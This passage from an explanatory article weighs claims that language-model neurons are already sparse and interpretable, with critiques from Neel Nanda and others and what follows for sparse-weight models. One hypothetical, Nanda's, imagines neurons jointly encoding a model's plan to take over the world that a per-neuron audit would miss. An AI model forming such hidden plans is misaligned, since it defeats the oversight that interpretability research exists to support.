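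Other work supports part of the claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly in neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In one of their experiments on a mixture-of-experts model, zeroing all but the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons on each token raised the loss by 2.9%.

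### What the sceptics say

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The 90% figure depends on how strict that definition is. With enough ingenuity, a person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so the theme has to predict new ones. The V-shape explanation passes this test at least informally, because it covers flames and foxes as well as cats and cars.

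Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron means would not reveal this.

The sparsity result may not mean that larger models are simpler, either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has many more in total, so someone tracing a prediction would have more neurons to deal with.

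testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the prompts that researchers study. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that works on common text may leave out exactly those cases. The same objection applies to the hand-written tasks for sparse models.

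### What it would mean for sparse models

If Cammarata is right that large dense models already have readable neurons, then readable neurons are a much weaker reason to use 100 to 1,000 times the compute to train a sparse model. He also objects in general to studying a second model in place of the original, and this objection applies to bridged sparse models.

Cammarata's results suggest that the 16-fold difference in circuit size could shrink as models grow. Gao and colleagues compared small models, and Cammarata holds that larger ones learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize, so a small dense model may be unusually hard to read. Nobody appears to have tested this or applied Cammarata's audit to a sparse and a dense model of equal loss, although OpenAI's released models would make part of that comparison possible.

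The argument about connections would still hold. In the earlier example of a model with 2,048 residual channels, a dense neuron reads from all of them, while a sparse neuron reads from about 8. A researcher who knows what every neuron responds to still doesn't know how thousands of small weights combine to produce that response. Cammarata's figures also cover only MLP neurons, while attention channels perform most of the computation in two of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand.

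Nanda's example shows where sparse weights could still be useful. Neurons for pointed objects and for socks can act together only if some later part of the model receives both signals. Almost every later part of a dense model does, but in a sparse model a researcher could follow the nonzero weights to list the parts that do. The list would grow with every layer, though, and most of the weights involved would still be unexplained.
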